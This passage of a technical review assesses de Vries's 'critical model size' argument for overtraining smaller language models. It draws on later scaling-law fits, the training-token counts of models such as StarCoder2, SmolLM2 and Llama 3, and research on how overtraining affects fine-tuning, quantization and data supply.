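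Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a more specific fault. In the Chinchilla formula, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In the runs they analysed, it helped the large model more. They therefore raised the sum of the two penalties to a power:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. They fitted the general formula to two sets of runs: Farseer, a collection of 404 results from other researchers, and SK-Grid, 134 models of their own. The best values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45. On training runs longer than those in the fit, the average prediction error fell from 1.98% to 0.88% for Farseer and from 1.44% to 0.58% for SK-Grid.

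Two models have the same loss under this formula whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal. The power k therefore drops out, and the equations for the overhead and the minimum size still apply with the new exponents:

| Runs and formula | Overhead at 50% | Overhead at 30% | Size where overhead is 100% | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, de Vries's exponents | 21% | 106% | 31% | 10% |
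| DeepMind, corrected | 26% | 161% | 34% | 15% |
| The 47 models, up to 100 tokens per parameter | 6% | 19% | 11% | 0.2% |
| The 47 models, all runs | 13% | 52% | 23% | 4% |
| Farseer, Chinchilla formula | 16% | 71% | 26% | 6% |
| Farseer, with k | 26% | 166% | 34% | 15% |
| SK-Grid, Chinchilla formula | 22% | 121% | 32% | 11% |
| SK-Grid, with k | 90% | impossible | 49% | 35% |

On both sets of runs, the better formula predicts that small models need more compute. On SK-Grid, it puts the minimum size at 35%, above de Vries's critical size, so a model at 30% could never catch up. But the exponents vary widely between the two sets. On DeepMind's original runs, Videau and colleagues found k much closer to 1 and no real gain in accuracy. The strict limit at 35% therefore comes from one collection of models, and it depends on extending the formula to unlimited text.

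Different coefficients can fit the same runs about equally well, which adds further uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for coefficients that fitted four sets of runs, including the reconstructed DeepMind data, at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, at 20 tokens per parameter. The resulting estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei didn't extrapolate to the extreme ratios of text to parameters needed to estimate a minimum size.

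The compute-optimal point is better supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its training advice.

### Code needs more text

De Vries's project trained models on code, where the optimum is different. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on up to 128 billion tokens of code. Their Chinchilla fit has exponents of 0.4853 for size and 0.2983 for data. It implies a compute overhead of 29% at half the optimal size and 183% at 30%, and a model below 14% of the optimal size could not catch up. The overhead curve is close to the corrected one for DeepMind's runs, but the optimal model is much smaller, with about 150 tokens per parameter at the largest budget they tested.

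The coefficients for code put SantaCoder at 84% of the optimal size instead of 45%, and its overhead at about 1% instead of 31%. BigCode trained the model on different code, so these figures are approximate, but SantaCoder was probably much closer to compute-optimal than de Vries thought.

Luo and colleagues also checked their fit with three larger runs, which all used about the same compute:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
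|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2657 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2623 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2629 | 0.2585 |

The measured gap between the two smaller models was about eight times the very small gap that the Chinchilla formula predicted. By the formula, the 1.34-billion-parameter model should need only 9% more training compute to match the 2.27-billion one. If the formula's data penalty is right, closing the measured gap would take about 110% more. That figure is rough because there was only one run at each ratio, but it suggests that the overhead can reach 100% well before a model shrinks to 30% of the optimum. In this case, the model was at 59%.

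## Did developers follow the path the post described?

De Vries closed his post by predicting that small, capable language models would arrive soon. His own project, BigCode, acted on the idea in 2024 when it released StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. In the paper describing the models, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote that they had trained "far beyond the compute-optimal number suggested by Chinchilla" and cited "Harm's law; de Vries, 2023". De Vries was one of the paper's two corresponding authors, so his own team was using the name "Harm's law". The citation doesn't mention a formula or a target size.

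The smallest model, StarCoder2-3B, seems to follow a row in de Vries's table that lists 2.96 billion parameters and 2.85 trillion tokens for a model at 30% of the optimal size. StarCoder2-3B trained on about 3.3 trillion tokens, which puts it at 29% of the optimal size with a compute overhead of 117%. But the 15-billion-parameter model trained on only 4.3 trillion tokens, which puts it at 48% with an overhead of 25%. It would have needed about 20 trillion tokens to reach 30%.

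The supply of code probably mattered more than the curve. BigCode had a little over 900 billion unique tokens and limited itself to five passes over them, or about 4.5 trillion tokens. By de Vries's formula, that is enough to train a model of up to about 4.4 billion parameters at 30% of the optimal size, or about 17 billion at 50%.

The formula also assumes fresh web text, while StarCoder2 trained mostly on repeated code. Under the coefficients that Luo and colleagues fitted to code, StarCoder2-3B was only moderately overtrained, at roughly 60% of the optimal size with a compute overhead of about 14%.

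A second citation appears in *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025), a Hugging Face paper whose authors include several people de Vries had thanked in his post. The paper cites him for the claim that better performance and cheaper inference make extended training "a worthwhile trade-off". The team went much further than he had recommended, training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. That model is 19% of the optimal size, well below his critical size.

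Training SmolLM2 took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $250,000. According to de Vries's formula, a model with 8.8 billion parameters could have reached the same loss on 360 billion tokens for about $42,000. SmolLM2 uses less compute per token at inference, which would make up for its extra training compute after about 6.6 trillion tokens of use. But Ben Allal and colleagues wanted a model for devices such as phones, where the larger one might not fit. If the device limits the model's size, knowing how much extra training still helps matters more to a developer than knowing the cheapest way to reach a given loss.

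### Later models on the curve

Other developers also went well past 30%. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives 15 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 3 8B. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) lists 11 trillion for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and 15 trillion for Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model. Ben Allal and colleagues report 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table compares each model with the optimal model with the same predicted loss, using both de Vries's exponents and the corrected Chinchilla fit.

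| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size fraction, de Vries | Overhead, de Vries | Size fraction, corrected | Overhead, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 86% | 1% | 58% | 14% |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.9 billion | 1 trillion | 58% | 12% | 44% | 41% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 15 billion | 4.3 trillion | 48% | 25% | 35% | 89% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 3 billion | 3.3 trillion | 29% | 117% | 26% | 280% |
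| Llama 3 8B, Apertus 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 27% | 155% | 24% | 450% |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 22% | 300% | 22% | 760% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | 19% | 490% | 20% | 1,200% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 17% | 790% | 19% | 2,000% |

De Vries pointed out that LLaMA-7B was far from the critical size and could have been smaller. A year later, Meta trained a slightly larger model on 15 times as much text. The last five rows fall below 30% on both curves, so developers accepted compute overheads that de Vries had thought impractical.

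These placements are rough because the models differ from DeepMind's in data and architecture, and because small changes in the exponents greatly change the largest overheads in the corrected column.

The formula's predicted loss can be a poor guide to how models compare in practice, including BigCode's own. It predicts a higher loss for StarCoder2-3B (2.07) than for the first StarCoder (2.01), but Lozhkov and colleagues found that the smaller model matched or beat the base version of the older one, with about a third less training compute. The training set had changed completely and was four times larger, so better data is a likely reason. The team couldn't explain why StarCoder2-7B did worse for its size than the 3B and 15B models.

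### Why models shrank, and which ones grew again

De Vries can't take much credit for the wider move to smaller models trained for longer. Meta had made its argument about inference costs in the LLaMA paper two months before his post. The largest commercial models then shrank too, for several reasons.

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the leading models had become about ten times smaller than OpenAI's GPT-4, which he put at 1.8 trillion parameters. Some of his evidence came from models with public sizes, such as Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion), which scored better than the original GPT-4.

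When a model's size was undisclosed, Erdil inferred it from speed and price. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens per second and cost $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. He used a model of inference costs to estimate that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, though he said the figure could be off by a factor of two. Prices also reflect profit margins, so these estimates are weaker evidence than published sizes.

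Erdil thought the surge in demand after ChatGPT had led companies to overtrain smaller models, which is the trade-off de Vries described. But he also gave other reasons why models had become smaller. Developers had switched from Kaplan's scaling advice to Chinchilla's, which reduced model sizes even for those who cared only about training cost. Models had begun to produce long chains of reasoning before answering, which made fast token generation more valuable. Developers were also training small models to imitate large ones and using compute to generate better training text. Erdil didn't estimate how much each factor contributed.

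He expected models to stop shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. He reasoned that a larger model gains more from a large inference budget, because a small one may lose track of long contexts or miss complex patterns. Roberts and colleagues later found an advantage for small models making repeated attempts, but that result came from tests with simple questions and very small models.

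The growth came later than Erdil expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies didn't have enough computing power to scale up the main training run while also running the inference and experiments that improved models more efficiently. OpenAI therefore released GPT-5 with less main training than its predecessor.

*Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were moving into models with trillions of parameters by June 2026. In August, TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion, both above Erdil's estimate for GPT-4.

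According to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026), the market-research firm Omdia found that the parameter counts of leading models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021. This five-year average could hide a fall followed by a recovery. Omdia also found that "small" had come to mean 7 to 14 billion parameters, up from about 100 million.

Developers may still be overtraining their models even as the models get larger. The compute-optimal size grows with the training budget, so a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can still be well below that size. Many of the largest models also use only some of their parameters for each token. Training and inference compute depend mainly on how many parameters are used per token, so the total count is a poor guide to where these models fall on de Vries's curve.

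### Fine-tuning an overtrained model

De Vries warned that two models with the same loss might not have the same abilities. He also worried about splitting long training runs across many processors, but this has proved manageable, at least for SmolLM2, which Hugging Face trained on 256 processors. At $2 to $3 per processor-hour, $250,000 pays for two to three weeks on that many processors.

The warning about abilities has held up better, partly because developers rarely release a model straight after its main training. They usually fine-tune it first, training it further on a smaller set of examples, often to make it follow instructions. Springer and colleagues tested whether longer main training always leads to a better model after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned copies saved at different points in the training of three open models, using the learning rate (the step size for adjusting the parameters)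 that worked best for each copy.

Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving with more training text. After fine-tuning on one set of instructions, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. It also did 2% worse on the ARC science questions. The extra text had lowered its overall performance to about that of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

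The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, where OLMo-1B is a little under a quarter of the optimal size on de Vries's curve. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, where it is about 40% of the optimal size. De Vries's recommended range of 40–60% may therefore avoid the problem, but the evidence comes from very few models, and the team left open whether OLMo-7B would decline with more training.

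Copies from a single run also differ in their learning rate, which shrinks as training goes on. To rule out the learning rate as the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and reduced the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added the same amount of random noise to the parameters, models that had trained longer lost more of their ability to predict text. With enough noise, longer training made the final result worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed, high learning rate had a similar effect.

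In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argued that lowering the learning rate during pretraining causes much of the damage. They measured how much small random changes to a model's parameters altered its predictions. In SmolLM3, this sensitivity stayed flat through most of pretraining and rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall. Fine-tuning then also began to erase more of the model's earlier abilities. Using a lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduced this loss. They said their evidence was correlational and couldn't prove the cause.

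In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested a constant learning rate as a remedy. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The model trained at a constant rate had a loss 0.048 higher than the best alternative, but after fine-tuning it scored 0.7 points higher on average across three tests. With a further stage of training on 500 billion tokens, the advantage was 1.4 points.

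In the 10²³ FLOP example, halving the model raises the size penalty by only 0.037. Yano and colleagues found that a model with a larger loss disadvantage than this could still do better after fine-tuning. A developer who compares models only by their loss after the main training could therefore choose the wrong one. But the experiment didn't vary the amount of text, so it can't show that a constant learning rate removes the harm from overtraining.

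### Quantization

Timbers had assumed that overtrained small models withstand compression as well as large ones. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found otherwise for quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer bits. They trained 465 models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters, and checked their predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens. The increase in loss from quantizing a finished model followed

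δ = C × (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) × e^(−P/γ_P)

where P is the number of bits per parameter and C and the three γ values are positive constants. Because γ_D and γ_N were similar, the damage depended mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. It also rose exponentially as the number of bits fell. Past a certain amount of text, quantization did more harm than the extra training did good, so further training made the compressed model worse.

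If Kumar and colleagues are right, de Vries's curve underestimates the extra training needed for a small model that will be quantized. A model at half the optimal size trains on nearly 5 times as many tokens per parameter as the optimal model with the same loss, and a model at 30% of the optimal size trains on 23 times as many. Quantization would therefore raise a smaller model's loss more than the optimal model's.

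Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argued that Kumar's team had largely mistaken the effect of the learning rate for an effect of the data. They measured quantization error in hundreds of saved copies from six families of open models, which had up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the error stayed fairly constant over trillions of tokens and then jumped when the learning rate fell.

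They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, along with separate versions that stopped as early as 12 billion. All had similar quantization errors once the learning rate had fallen. When they repeated part of Kumar's analysis with a learning rate that stayed constant until near the end, the 160-million-parameter model's error no longer grew with more training text. A 70-million-parameter model's error still grew, but more slowly.

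This is strong evidence that overtraining needn't make quantization much worse, because it includes trillion-token runs and a direct comparison of schedules. The smallest model still showed some effect, so developers should still test a compressed model before assuming that its size advantage will last. Averaging the parameters of several versions of a model also reduced the error.

### Distillation and the supply of text

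De Vries assumed a developer trains the small model from scratch. A developer who already has a good large model can instead use distillation, training the small one to imitate it. According to Ben Allal and colleagues, Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by removing parameters from an 8-billion-parameter model, then using distillation on 9 trillion tokens. De Vries's curve can't give the overhead for Llama 3.2 1B, because much of what that model learned came from models Meta had already trained.

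Distillation requires extra computation. If an 8-billion-parameter teacher processes every training token, it uses about 16 billion operations per token, while training a 1-billion-parameter student takes about 6 billion. The method adds the least computation when the developer needs the teacher anyway or can store its outputs and use them for several students.

Text can also run out before compute does. Ben Allal and colleagues tried to stay within four or five passes over most of their data. In their tests, one set of mathematical web pages stopped helping after about ten passes. Developers have found far more general text than BigCode had code. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text. The largest model De Vries lists at 30% of the optimal size has 20.6 billion parameters and would need 28.5 trillion tokens.

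At larger compute budgets, developers may not have enough unique text to train smaller models. To match the loss of an optimal model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a model 30% as large would need about 260 trillion tokens by de Vries's coefficients, or 140 trillion by the corrected ones. A developer with 30 trillion unique tokens would have to train on them about five to nine times, generate more text or train a larger model. At this scale, limited data is a reason to choose a larger model even when a smaller one would cost less to run.
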